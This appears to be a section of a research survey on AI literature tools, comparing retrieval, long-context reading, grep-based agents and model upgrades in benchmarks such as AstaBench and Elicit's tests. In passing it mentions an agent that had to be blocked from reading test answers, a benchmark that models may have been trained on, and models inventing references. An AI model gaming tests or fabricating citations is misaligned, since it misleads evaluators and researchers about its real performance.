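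Even so, a model may catch many of its own mistakes when it checks them separately. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), six systems received real papers and reported whether earlier work had addressed a research question. They described a paper as a near match 38 times, and independent checks rejected 26 of these claims. When the systems checked the claims themselves, they rejected 21 of the 26 wrong ones and kept 9 of the 12 correct ones. This raised the share of correct claims from 32% (12 of 38) to 64% (9 of 14). *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* reports that checking each claim against retrieved sources also improved medical answers, and helped smaller models most.

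### Invented references in published papers

Invented references are becoming more common in papers, although looking up a reference is easy and reliable. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. They measured the share of titles they could not find in any index and subtracted the share from before chatbots became common, which reflects ordinary errors. They estimate that the four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. That August, invented references made up 0.2% to 0.4% of references in three of the collections and 1.9% in the social science collection.

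An audit by Topaz and colleagues in *The Lancet* gives far lower numbers. It found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). Zhao and colleagues estimate about twice as many invented references for PubMed Central in a single month. One likely reason for the difference is that the audit verified only references with an identifier, and many invented references may have none. Both studies found a steep rise in invented references. *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (林, 2026) reports that the audit found about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 56.9 in early 2026.

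More researchers now use models to write, so the rise doesn't mean that models are getting worse. References also often go unchecked. In a survey of 94 researchers by Xu and colleagues, 41.5% of authors admitted to copying reference entries without checking them, and 76.7% of reviewers did not check references thoroughly. When Zhao and colleagues followed biology preprints to publication, 85.3% of the invented references were still in the published versions.

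Published papers that contain invented references also make lookups less reliable. Google Scholar creates an entry for a cited work even if it has never found the work itself, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries that match no real publication. A literature tool should therefore accept a reference only if it can find the paper or the publisher's record of it.

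## Can long context windows or file-reading agents replace retrieval?

When a search system leaves out a passage, the model never receives it. Two newer approaches avoid this by letting the model search the documents itself. Developers can put whole papers, or a whole collection, into the context window and let the model find the relevant parts. They can instead give an agent the files and let it search them with the commands a programmer would use.

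### What it costs to read everything

Scholar QA's index holds about 24 passages of up to 480 tokens for each full-text paper. That is at most 11,700 tokens per paper, which the table below rounds to 10,000. Anthropic charges $2 per million input tokens for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from $0.10 for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. Both models have a context window of 1 million tokens. The input for one question then costs:

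| Text supplied | Tokens | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten passages | 4,800 | $0.0005 | $0.01 |
| One paper | 10,000 | $0.001 | $0.02 |
| 100 papers | 1 million | $0.10 | $2 |
| Asta's 12.4 million full-text papers | 124 billion | $12,400 | $248,000 |

The last row would take 124,000 requests for one question. Even 100 papers would leave no room in the context window for an answer, so the practical limit is about 90. Reading 90 papers with Sonnet costs $1.80, almost 190 times as much as reading ten passages. But OpenAI's Deep Research cost the same per question in the DR Tulu tests, and a researcher might well pay that for an important question.

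Some models cost much more. GPT-6 Astra accepts at most 922,000 input tokens, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a price of $10 per million tokens for the 272,000-token window and $20 for the full one, so 90 papers would cost $18. Anthropic, however, set a single rate for inputs of any length in *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*.

Caching makes repeated questions cheaper, because the developer stores the processed text and charges less to reuse it. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million new tokens and $0.20 per million cached ones, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Someone with 20 papers on astronauts' health would pay about $1.60 for the input to the first question and 4 cents for each one after that, which is about what ten new passages would cost. Storing the text can cost extra; AWS adds 25% and offers to keep it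 for 30 minutes. But caching only helps if the next question concerns the same papers, and something still has to pick those 20 out of 12.4 million.

### Early comparisons

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early research on long inputs. *Lost in the Middle* (Nelson Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that models did worse when the relevant information was in the middle of the input than when it was near the beginning or end. Du and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy fell as the input grew, even when the model had all the evidence it needed.

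In 2024, Zhuowan Li and colleagues found that giving a model the full text generally produced more accurate answers than RAG but cost far more. They therefore proposed Self-Route, which tries RAG first and supplies the full text only if the model replies that it can't answer from the retrieved passages.

### Which models benefit from the full text?

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Route Before Retrieve*, tested both approaches with models of very different sizes. The questions came from LaRA, a benchmark about long documents such as novels and financial reports. With RAG, each model received the five best passages after reranking. A grader scored the answers from 0 to 4, and these are the results for Qwen3 models that answered without reasoning first:

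| Model size | Five passages | Full document | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 2.70 | 2.13 | −0.57 |
| 4B | 3.08 | 2.89 | −0.19 |
| 8B | 3.13 | 2.98 | −0.15 |
| 30B | 3.18 | 3.37 | +0.19 |
| 235B | 3.32 | 3.46 | +0.14 |

The full document made the small models' answers worse and the large models' answers better. The two largest models were also newer versions, so size may not be the only reason for the difference. Reasoning also helped, and with it the 8B model did equally well with or without the full document.

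Even for the 235B model, the full document produced a better answer than the five passages on only 34% of the questions. On the rest, the passages did at least as well for a small fraction of the price. A tool can therefore save money by choosing the method for each question. One way of choosing, Self-Route, scored 3.39 and used the full document for 41% of questions. The new method, Pre-Route, has a model choose before any search, using the question and the document's title, type, length and opening lines. It scored 3.47, which matched the score for always supplying the full document, but used the full document for only 29% of questions.

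### Eleven papers or three paragraphs

Banerjee and colleagues ran a test closer to how a literature tool is used. They used QASPER, a set of questions about papers on language processing, with answers and evidence marked by experts. Each question referred to its paper by the first author's surname or by two or three words of the title. The model received the right paper mixed with ten others, the top three paragraphs from an embedding search of those 11 papers, or those paragraphs with their papers' titles and abstracts. A language model graded the answers from 0 to 1.

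| Model | All 11 papers | Three paragraphs | Paragraphs with titles and abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.47 |

These scores come from only 38 questions, but all five models did best with the full papers. Three open models also did best with the full papers on a set of 200 questions. With retrieved paragraphs, the five commercial models declined to answer 24% to 40% of these answerable questions, compared with 13% to 18% when they had the full papers.

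The comparison somewhat understates what retrieval can do. Three paragraphs are far fewer than the 50 passages Scholar QA selects. Many of the failures also came from missing information about which paper a paragraph belonged to, and four of the five models improved when the titles and abstracts were restored. A literature tool with a database of authors and titles could look up the right paper before searching inside it.

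### Do models still lose track in long inputs?

The best models now find plainly stated facts in very long inputs. Banerjee and colleagues hid two related facts at random places among thousands of unrelated ones and asked a question that required both. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% of questions correctly at every length up to 1 million characters, which is roughly 200,000 to 260,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed above 93% up to 700,000 characters.

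Models differ more when the question and the evidence use different words. In one example, the text mentions that Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question is which character cannot eat brandade, so the model has to know that brandade contains fish. In a version of this test, the researchers put one needed sentence in the middle of a long text and another elsewhere, and asked models to cite both.

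| Model | Cited the middle sentence | Cited the second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5 | 95.1% | 98.6% |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 78.5% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 71.3% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.6% | 21.4% |
| gpt-oss-120B (open) | 26.1% | 29.4% |

GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 cited the middle sentence more often than the other sentence, the opposite of what *Lost in the Middle* would suggest. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of position, because the other sentence stated general knowledge. A model may have left it uncited because its training data already included the fact.

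Asking for citations can raise a model's score. On the harder single-sentence version, Sonnet and Gemini models gained 9 to 19 points at lengths between 300,000 and 900,000 characters when they had to name the lines that supported their answer. The request made no difference for gpt-oss-120B.

Embedding search also has trouble with questions like the one about brandade, because a sentence about a vegan doesn't closely resemble a question about a fish dish. To be sure of including both sentences needed for the answer from a text of 1 million characters, the search had to return 920 lines, more than a fifth of the text.

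### Questions that need every document

A search can find some of the evidence a question needs and miss the rest. Banerjee and colleagues measured this on MultiHop-RAG, a collection of 609 news articles with questions that each need two to four facts from different articles. The top ten retrieved passages contained at least one of the facts for 82% of questions, but all of them for only 19%.

With those ten passages, GPT-5 answered 60% of a sample of 50 questions correctly, Sonnet 4.5 48% and Gemini 3 Flash 44%. With full articles, they answered 86%, 82% and 78%. But the researchers supplied every article the question needed, along with 20 others, so the 26-to-34-point difference includes the benefit of a perfect search, which no real tool has. Even this collection of 609 short articles comes to 1.2 million tokens, which would not fit into a current context window.

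Some research questions can have many relevant papers. Suppose a reviewer has 80 trials and wants to know how many lost more than a fifth of their participants. Ten retrieved passages can't answer this, however good the ranking is. The model could read all 80 papers at once, or a tool could have it read each paper separately and put the results in a table, as Elicit does. Both methods process about 800,000 tokens, so they cost about the same. Reading the papers separately avoids the problems with long inputs and gives the reviewer a result to check for each paper.

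### Searching the files directly

Programmers often search files with grep, a command that prints every line containing a given string. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, gave search agents grep and other terminal commands instead of a retriever, and called this direct corpus interaction. On the question about Vanuatu's independence, for example, an agent could find all lines that mention "Moana", keep only those that also contain "prime minister", and then open the file around a promising match. The method requires no index, so it also works on files that change every day.

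On BrowseComp-Plus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 69.0% of the questions correctly with an embedding retriever and 80.0% with terminal commands. The total cost for the 830 questions fell from $1,440 to $1,016. Li and colleagues also tested the much cheaper GPT-5.4 nano on 100 of the questions:

| Access to the documents | Accuracy | Relevant documents found | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 32% | 42.8% | $0.053 |
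| Embedding retriever | 45% | 56.7% | $0.050 |
| grep and reading files | 61% | – | $0.036 |
| All terminal commands | 73% | 28.0% | $0.102 |

With terminal commands, the agent found half as many relevant documents as with the embedding retriever, yet it answered far more questions correctly. Finding one useful document was often enough, because the agent could then search inside it for names and dates to follow up. Sonnet's results fit this explanation. With terminal commands, it correctly answered 176 questions that it had missed with the retriever. For 142 of these questions, the retriever had returned at least one relevant document, and for 59 it had returned all of them.

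The short previews in the standard BrowseComp-Plus setup may therefore have been a bigger problem than the retriever. Agents that could both search an index and look inside the documents scored highly in the experiments by Hsu and colleagues and in *CORE*.

The benefit was also much smaller on SciFact, the test closest to literature search. In this test, a system has to find abstracts that support or contradict a scientific claim among 5,183 abstracts. Sonnet 4.6 with terminal commands scored 75.7 out of 100 for its ranking, and the best conventional system scored 75.5. On biology questions that needed more reasoning to match with a text, Sonnet led 77.1 to 58.2.

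The method gets worse quickly as the collection grows. Li and colleagues added general web pages to BrowseComp-Plus and retested Sonnet on 100 questions. Going from 100,000 to 200,000 documents lowered accuracy by 13.6 points and raised the average number of tool calls from 38.5 to 86.9. With 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5%, and 20 runs ran out of tool calls. The 37.5% probably excludes those 20 runs, since it isn't a whole number of questions out of 100, and counting them as failures would give 30%. Asta has about 30 times as many full-text papers as the largest collection tested has documents.

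Results depend on the questions as well as the size of the collection. With 21 million short Wikipedia passages to search, Sonnet still answered 83% of questions from six other tests correctly. Those questions often name a person or place that grep can search for, and Sonnet probably knew many of the answers already. A researcher who doesn't know the right technical term has no such string to search for.

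### Retrieval without a retriever

*Retriever-Free Retrieval* (Wan, Jünger and colleagues, 2026) describes DecisionRAG, a system that finds passages by working through a collection from broad topics to single paragraphs. It uses a decision model, which has a language model's knowledge but returns probabilities for a set of answers instead of writing text. This model can judge many options at once, so it is much faster than one that has to write out its choices.

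To answer questions from Natural Questions, the system searched 2.68 million paragraphs from 108,626 Wikipedia pages, which were sorted into 1,000 groups. The decision model used one-sentence summaries to choose the best 150 groups. It then chose 30 pages from the roughly 17,500 titles in those groups and ranked their paragraphs. This took 1.7 seconds and cost 2.3 cents per question. In a test on 100 questions, GPT-5 took over four minutes and cost 57 cents to make the same choices in writing. It put a correct paragraph first 59% of the time, compared with 65% for the decision model.

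Wan and colleagues also used the decision model to rerank the results of an ordinary embedding search. This makes it possible to see how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the new way of searching:

| Method | Correct paragraph ranked first | Recall in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding search, 8B reranker | 48.0% | 89.0% |
| Embedding search, decision model as reranker | 59.4% | – |
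| DecisionRAG | 65.4% | 86.7% |
| DecisionRAG plus embedding results | 66.4% | 88.9% |

Replacing the reranker while keeping the embedding search produced 11.4 points of the 17.4-point gain over the 8B reranker, and navigating through the groups added the other 6. DecisionRAG had slightly lower recall in the top ten, but adding the embedding results brought it back up.

Better ranking also improved the final answers only slightly. When Qwen3.5-27B answered from the top five passages, its exact-match score was 52.4% with the 8B reranker and 54.2% with DecisionRAG. The model reads all five passages, so which one comes first matters less.

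DecisionRAG still needs preparation similar to building an index. The researchers formed the 1,000 groups with an embedding network, and another language model wrote the summaries. The system also cannot recover a page after discarding its group. When it kept only 1% of the groups, recall in the top ten fell to 63.7%.

Larger collections need more levels. If each group has at most $b$ members and one decision takes $t$ seconds, searching $N$ passages takes about

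$$t\,\lceil \log_b N \rceil$$

With $b=100$ and $t=0.2$, searching Scholar QA's 285.6 million passages would require five levels and take about one second. The system would discard groups at four of those levels, so if it kept the right group 95% of the time at each one, it would keep the correct passage only 81% of the time. Wan and colleagues did not test a collection of that size.

### How much separate value does search keep?

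All these substitutes move work from the search system to the model, so in the accuracy formula, the chance of finding the evidence depends even more on the model's abilities. Where a substitute works better than ordinary search, a better retriever adds less to accuracy and a better model adds more. This shift hurts weak models. In the Qwen3 results, the 1.7B model did much better when a search system chose its passages than when it had to find them in the full document.

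But a tool can still improve without a better model. GPT-5.4 nano's score on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 45% to 73% with the same weights, because it had a better way to look through the documents. The makers of a literature tool can give their agent both an index and a way to search inside papers without training a new model.

### What still requires an index

Scale is the clearest reason to keep an index. An index can quickly select a few hundred candidates from millions of papers for a model to read in full. Context windows would have to grow more than 100,000-fold to hold Asta's full-text papers, and at current prices few people would pay to fill them. Long context could therefore realistically replace retrieval for choosing passages within a small set of papers, but not for finding that set.

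Access rights are another reason to keep retrieval. An agent can run grep only on files it can reach, and few researchers have copies of millions of paywalled papers. A company such as Consensus can make agreements with publishers and index their papers for all its users. A retrieval system can also check what each user may read before any text reaches the model. If an agent has terminal access instead, someone has to restrict its files separately. Li and colleagues, for example, had to block their agent from the test data folder so that it could not read the answers.

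Systematic reviews also need a record of the search that others can check and repeat. A fixed query on a saved copy of an index returns the same list every time, and reviewers can report how many papers it found and why they excluded some. An agent's grep commands are just as repeatable on unchanged files, and a tool can log every one. But the agent may choose different commands the next time, and a reader would have to follow dozens of them to see what it missed. A model that reads 90 papers at once leaves no such log. It can cite the lines it used, as in the tests by Banerjee and colleagues, but those citations don't show which papers it ruled out or why.

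## What happens to a literature tool when its model is upgraded?

GPT-5.4 nano answered far more questions once it had a better way to look through the documents. The reverse experiment keeps the tool and replaces its model. Makers of literature tools do this whenever a promising model comes out, but they seldom publish a full comparison. The most detailed public results come from *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), which tested 57 agents on a collection of more than 2,400 research problems. Many of the agents differed only in their language model.

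### One pipeline, several models

ScholarQA-CS2, one part of AstaBench, tests reports with citations on 100 computer science questions, such as how researchers typically evaluate diversity in recommendation systems. A language model grades the coverage and precision of each answer and of its citations, and the final score is the average of these four grades.

Scholar QA answered the questions with the same fixed steps whichever model it used. Bragg and colleagues compared it with a plain search agent called ReAct. Both searched the same collection of papers, so the differences between them can't be due to a larger index.

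| Model | Plain agent | Scholar QA | Scholar QA's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 24.8 | – | – |
| GPT-4o mini | – | 78.5 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.8 | 87.7 | 34.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 78.3 | 86.2 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5 | 79.8 | 85.9 | 6.1 |

For the three models tested both as plain agents and in the pipeline, scores spanned 27 points as plain agents but less than 2 in the pipeline. Even GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, scored 78.5 in the pipeline at about 1 cent per question. GPT-5 scored about the same when run as a plain agent, but cost 37 cents per question.

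The confidence intervals suggest why the pipeline helped Gemini 2.5 Flash so much. As a plain agent, it scored 52.8 ± 8.0. With 100 questions, this implies a standard deviation of about 41 points, so some of its reports must have been very good and others nearly worthless. Suppose a share $p$ of the reports scored $v$ and the rest scored zero. Then

$$\text{mean} = p\,v,\qquad \text{standard deviation} = v\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

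Solving for Gemini 2.5 Flash gives $p=0.63$ and $v=84$, so its results look like those of an agent that wrote a good report 63% of the time and failed completely otherwise. For GPT-5, the same calculation gives $p=0.95$ and $v=84$. Bragg and colleagues observed that weaker models often took extra steps or got stuck in loops. Much of the 35-point advantage may therefore have come from making sure the model finished its report rather than from finding better papers.

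Ai2 built both Scholar QA and the benchmark, which could favour its own tool. But two commercial tools from other developers, Elicit (85.5) and SciSpace Deep Review (84.6), scored about as well. According to Bragg and colleagues, all three tools led because of their citation grades. If Scholar QA and the plain GPT-5 agent wrote equally good answers, a 6-point difference in the average would mean a 12-point difference in citation grades. Scholar QA extracts quotes before it writes, which should improve its citation grades.

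### Finding papers and filling in tables

On PaperFindingBench, Asta's Paper Finder had a clear advantage over plain agents, even when those agents used newer models. The benchmark has 267 test queries, some from users of Ai2's tools. For most queries, the score combines estimated recall with a measure of how well the system ranked the papers.

| System and model | Score | Cost per query |
|---|---|---|
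| Paper Finder, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o | 39.7 | $0.06 |
| Plain agent, GPT-5 | 26.4 | $0.43 |
| Plain agent, o3 | 19.3 | $0.52 |
| Plain agent, GPT-4o | 12.9 | $0.27 |
| Plain agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.5 | $1.20 |

Upgrading the plain agent from GPT-4o to GPT-5 doubled its score, but Paper Finder was still 13 points ahead. Bragg and colleagues did not test Paper Finder with newer models, so it isn't clear whether an upgrade would help it too.

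The size of Paper Finder's lead depended partly on the instructions. Ai2's original announcement, *AstaBench* (2025), reported that Paper Finder scored more than twice as high as its closest rival. Ai2 later changed the instructions to describe the scoring criteria more fairly. The plain agents' scores then rose and their costs roughly doubled, while Paper Finder's results stayed the same because it used its own version of that part of the instructions. The queries came from Ai2's internal tests of Paper Finder. On 75 biology questions from another research group, Paper Finder found the right paper 90.7% of the time and the plain GPT-5 agent 82.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

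Another test supplied the papers and had the systems build a table comparing them. Eight models ran both as plain agents and inside Asta Table Synthesis, a specialised pipeline:

| Model | Plain agent | Table Synthesis | Table Synthesis's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 9.5 | 26.4 | 16.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7 | 31.1 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.2 | 34.4 | 9.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.5 | 37.2 | 11.7 |
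| GPT-4.1 | 27.5 | 38.8 | 11.3 |
| o3 | 32.9 | 41.6 | 8.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 32.1 | 41.7 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5 | 29.4 | 42.6 | 13.2 |

The pipeline helped every model, most of them by a similar amount. Its results also improved with better models, rising 16 points from Llama 4 Scout to GPT-5. On this task, a tool's makers could therefore gain from improving either the pipeline or the model. Upgrading from GPT-5 mini to GPT-5 was poor value, however, because GPT-5 mini did almost as well at 13% of the cost.

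The reports on ScholarQA-CS2 may have improved too, even though their grades don't reflect it. Scholar QA scored between 85 and 89 with every model except GPT-4o mini, which left little room for a better model to score noticeably higher. The tables scored much lower, so differences between models were easier to detect.

### Why GPT-5 did not help some pipelines

Three of Ai2's specialised agents scored lower with GPT-5 than with an older model, but all three differences are within the margin of error. Scholar QA fell from 87.7 with Gemini 2.5 Flash to 85.9, and its cost per question rose from $0.13 to $1.10. DataVoyager, which analyses datasets, fell from 31.1 with o3 to 29.6. Asta Code, which runs published machine-learning experiments, fell from 16.3 with GPT-4.1 to 13.5. These results are weak evidence that GPT-5 made the agents worse, but stronger evidence that it did not bring them the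 large gains it brought to some plain agents. On ScholarQA-CS2, for example, the plain agent scored 13 points higher with GPT-5 than with o3.

Bragg and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have trained GPT-5 to work well in ReAct-style agents, and that the model adapts less well to other workflows. If so, and if other developers do the same, specialised pipelines may become less valuable.

Their results with Smolagents Coder, a general agent that writes code to call its tools, only partly support this explanation. When the task was to run published experiments, GPT-5 scored 41.1% as a plain ReAct agent and 3.6% in Smolagents Coder. Claude Sonnet 4 also did worse in Smolagents Coder, but its score fell less, from 22.6% to 11.7%. On a set of complete research projects, however, GPT-5 did better in Smolagents Coder (62.8%) than in ReAct (30.0%).

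A simpler explanation may be that a fixed pipeline makes little use of what GPT-5 does best. As a plain agent, GPT-5 can search again when its evidence has a gap. Scholar QA follows the same steps however well the model can plan, and cheaper models already carried out those steps well enough to get high grades.

### What researchers preferred

Researchers' preferences also show that a newer model does not always write better answers from the same search results. Ai2's *SciArena* (2025) describes a website where researchers asked questions about the literature and received two answers from different models. A search pipeline adapted from Scholar QA gave both models the same passages. The researchers voted for the better answer before learning which model had written each one.

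OpenAI's o3 led the ranking in June 2025 and again when Ai2 closed the site in July 2026. It finished ahead of several later models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Voters found its answers more detailed and more to the point. The models Ai2 names in its summary all date from 2025, so the result may not hold for the stronger models of 2026.

Voters who explained their choices mentioned citation quality most often (23.4% of explanations), followed by completeness and depth (19.1%). This supports giving citations a large weight in ScholarQA-CS2. Using a language model as the grader is harder to defend. When Ai2 had models predict which of two answers researchers would prefer, the best model was right only 65.1% of the time. Grading reports against detailed criteria, as ScholarQA-CS2 does, may be easier, but a difference of a point or two between models probably means little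 to users.

### Stronger plain agents

By April 2026, a plain agent with Claude Opus 4.7 had passed Ai2's best specialised system, Asta v0, on AstaBench as a whole. Asta v0 sends each problem to one of five specialised agents and uses five models from 2024 and 2025. Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026) reports overall scores of 53.0% for Asta v0, 58.0% for the plain agent with Claude Opus 4.7 and 52.9% for one with GPT-5.5. The best plain agent in 2025, which used GPT-5, had scored 44.0%.

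This does not mean that plain agents had become better at literature work. The overall score is the average of four categories, and most of Asta v0's original lead over GPT-5 came from complete research projects:

| Category | Asta v0 | Plain agent, GPT-5 | Contribution to Asta v0's overall lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature | 62.2 | 54.6 | +1.9 |
| Writing and running code | 47.6 | 55.0 | −1.9 |
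| Data analysis | 33.2 | 30.5 | +0.7 |
| Complete research projects | 68.8 | 36.1 | +8.2 |

According to Ai2, the newest models raised the top scores substantially in coding and complete projects, but only moderately in literature and data analysis. A plain agent could therefore outscore Asta v0 overall and still score lower on literature.

The new models also used more computation. Ai2 ran the Claude and GPT models at very high reasoning effort, whereas general agents in 2025 had used medium effort. The average cost per problem rose from $0.31 with GPT-5 to $1.61 with GPT-5.5 and $3.54 with Opus 4.7. The old models might have achieved some of the improvement at higher effort.

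Specialised systems can still lead when they use a newer model. In September 2026, *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported a score of 81.6% on the hardest set of complete research projects. The system used DeepSeek V4 Pro and had steps for planning, running experiments, repairing failures and checking claims. Asta v0 scored 67.3% on the same tasks in 2025, though Ai2 has since switched to a stricter grading model. These tasks mostly involve programming, so the results are weak evidence about whether a literature pipeline would gain as much from a newer model.

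### Data extraction from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5

In data extraction, the tool already has the paper, so the results depend less on search and more on how well the model reads. Yet in two comparisons, researchers at Thermo Fisher Scientific, a supplier of scientific equipment and services, found that later models were only modestly better than GPT-4.

The first, presented in May 2026, changed only the model. *From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2*, by Farraia, Pandey and colleagues, compared a system based on GPT-4 with GPT-5.2, using the same prompts, templates and lung cancer studies. Both models found the basic study characteristics and main outcomes with little need for human correction. They differed mainly on details that were complex or ambiguously reported. The researchers concluded that GPT-5.2 did at least as well as GPT-4, but they compared the results qualitatively and gave no accuracy figures.

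The second comparison, from November 2026, has figures but is less controlled. In *Comparison of GPT-5 Models for Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Assisted Data Extraction*, Farraia, Shree and colleagues developed a new prompt and extracted data from ten clinical trials. They counted a value as correct if it agreed with a systematic review by people. GPT-5.5 matched or exceeded the 84% average that GPT-4 reached in a June 2024 evaluation. GPT-5.5 took 3 to 5 minutes per paper, compared with more than an hour for a person, but people still had to check everything.

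These small gains do not necessarily mean that the models read equally well. Most errors in the second study were incomplete answers or answers with too much information, and a more precise template might prevent some of them without a new model. If the human reviewers made mistakes or interpreted an ambiguous table differently from the model, even a perfect model would score below 100%.

Elicit found a larger difference between two models released in the same month. Its *Evaluating Claude Opus 4.5* reports that Opus 4.5 was 96.5% accurate at answering questions and extracting data from papers, compared with 89.4% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Switching from Gemini to Opus would therefore remove two thirds of the errors. But on a stricter measure, which also required answers to be direct and supported by the paper, Opus led by less (76% to 71%), and Gemini was slightly better at supporting its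 claims.

For written reports, Elicit compared Opus 4.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model it had previously tested for this task. Opus made about 20% fewer claims, and a larger share of them had good support. The last two columns combine these figures, starting from a Sonnet report with 100 claims:

| Model | Well supported | Poorly supported | Well-supported claims | Poorly supported claims |
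|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 54% | 40% | 54 | 40 |
| Opus 4.5 | 62% | 31% | about 50 | about 25 |

Opus thus made slightly fewer well-supported claims but far fewer poorly supported ones, so a larger share of its claims were well supported. Elicit also read five pairs of reports closely and found that the two models reached the same conclusions.

### How Elicit and Consensus change their models

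Elicit made Opus 4.5 available three days after the model's release, but at first only to subscribers on its more expensive plans. In the same week, Elicit told users that its reports had become twice as fast and now contained more prose and fewer bullet points. A user who compared reports from before and after that week would have seen the combined effect of these changes. Two people testing Elicit on the same day could also have used different models if they had different plans.

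Users do not always learn which model they are using. In another message, Elicit said that it always tests and uses the best models from all providers. But its public update log (Elicit, 2026) has almost 70 entries from January 2024 to September 2026, and only one headline names a language model, Opus 4.5.

Elicit has also changed the process around the model. In the version of its Research Agent released in August 2026, one model writes an answer, a second criticises it, and the first revises it. Elicit's *BioDecisionBench* reports that the agent scored 76.6% on 40 tasks about decisions in drug development, compared with 68.7% for Claude Opus 5 and 66.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In preliminary tests without the criticism and revision, the agent did not outperform the other systems. Its lead therefore seems to have come from the extra steps, not from better search alone.

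The comparison needs independent confirmation because Elicit wrote the tasks and gave the second model guidance on common reasoning errors in this field. Elicit also writes in its log that "Models are trained on BioDecisionBench". This could mean that Elicit trained the agent on the test, or only that it used the benchmark to guide development.

Consensus, which began as a search engine that summarised papers, changed both its model and its design when it introduced agents in October 2025. According to OpenAI, Consensus chose GPT-5 over GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro because it was better at calling tools and planned more reliably. An agent depends on these abilities much more than a fixed pipeline does, so a future upgrade may affect Consensus more than it would have affected the earlier version. Elicit is also moving towards agents, and in September 2026 it began turning its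 separate tools for finding papers and extracting data into skills that its Research Agent can use.

Ai2 replaced the large models behind Asta's fast reports with a small one, AstaBrief-8B. According to Ai2, the small model's training data included pairs of reports by larger models, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, labeled with which report was better. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, which had also written some of the reports, judged the pairs, and Ai2 kept only those on which they agreed. Such training lets a tool keep some of the benefit of a strong model without running it for every user.

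### When a tool changes after a test

A commercial literature tool's answers can change even when its maker leaves its search and prompts alone. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* describes an incident in August 2025 in which Anthropic updated the software that runs its models. For 56.5 hours, some requests to Claude Opus 4.1 got worse answers, although the model's name and version number stayed the same. A literature tool that relied on Opus 4.1 could have made more mistakes during that time.

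Researchers can reduce this problem by requesting a dated version of a model, but they do not always do so. Bragg and colleagues note that they ran Scholar QA with undated versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Someone who repeated the test with the same model names could therefore be using different models. Anyone testing a commercial tool has even less control, and should at least record the date, plan and settings, and the model if the company discloses it.

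## How accurately do Elicit, Consensus and Semantic Scholar find and extract evidence?

Systematic reviews make good tests of literature tools because they list the studies they included and tabulate the data they extracted. Researchers can give a tool the same question or the same papers and compare the results. Nearly all the independent tests concern Elicit, and most used versions from 2023 to early 2025, so the most recent figures come from Elicit itself. There is much less research on Consensus. *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Academic Research* searched 210 library databases for work on it in December 2024, and only four of them returned anything relevant.

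### Finding papers

In early 2025, Lau and Golder used Elicit to repeat the searches of four reviews (*Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, 2025). They asked one question per review. Elicit picked the 500 most relevant papers and screened them against criteria that Lau and Golder had adjusted to match the original review.

| Review | Elicit's recall | Elicit's precision | Original search's recall | Original search's precision |
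|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms of vaping | 27.6% | 42.1% | 96.6% | 14.7% |
| Cost-effectiveness of exercise programmes | 25.5% | 43.3% | 98.0% | 1.0% |
| Vasodilators in fertility treatment | 69.2% | 46.2% | 92.3% | 13.8% |
| Breast reconstruction | 35.6% | 35.6% | 91.1% | 0.7% |

Elicit also found 11 eligible studies that the original searches had missed. Four of them were fertility trials absent from MEDLINE and Embase, two large medical databases. The original searches' estimated recall is probably somewhat too high, because the calculation leaves out any studies that both methods missed.

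The precision figures are not comparable because Elicit's was measured after screening and the original searches' before it. Before screening, Elicit's four lists of 500 papers contained 115 relevant studies, a precision of 5.8%, compared with an average of 7.6% for the original searches, so Elicit's high precision came from screening rather than a better search.

Lau and Golder's counts also show where Elicit lost the other studies. Elicit searched Semantic Scholar's index, so it could not find any study that wasn't in that index.

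| What happened to the 206 relevant studies | Number | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Elicit included them | 81 | – |
| Missing from Semantic Scholar's index | 15 | Coverage |
| In the index, but not in Elicit's top 500 | 76 | Search |
| In the top 500, but screened out | 34 | Model |

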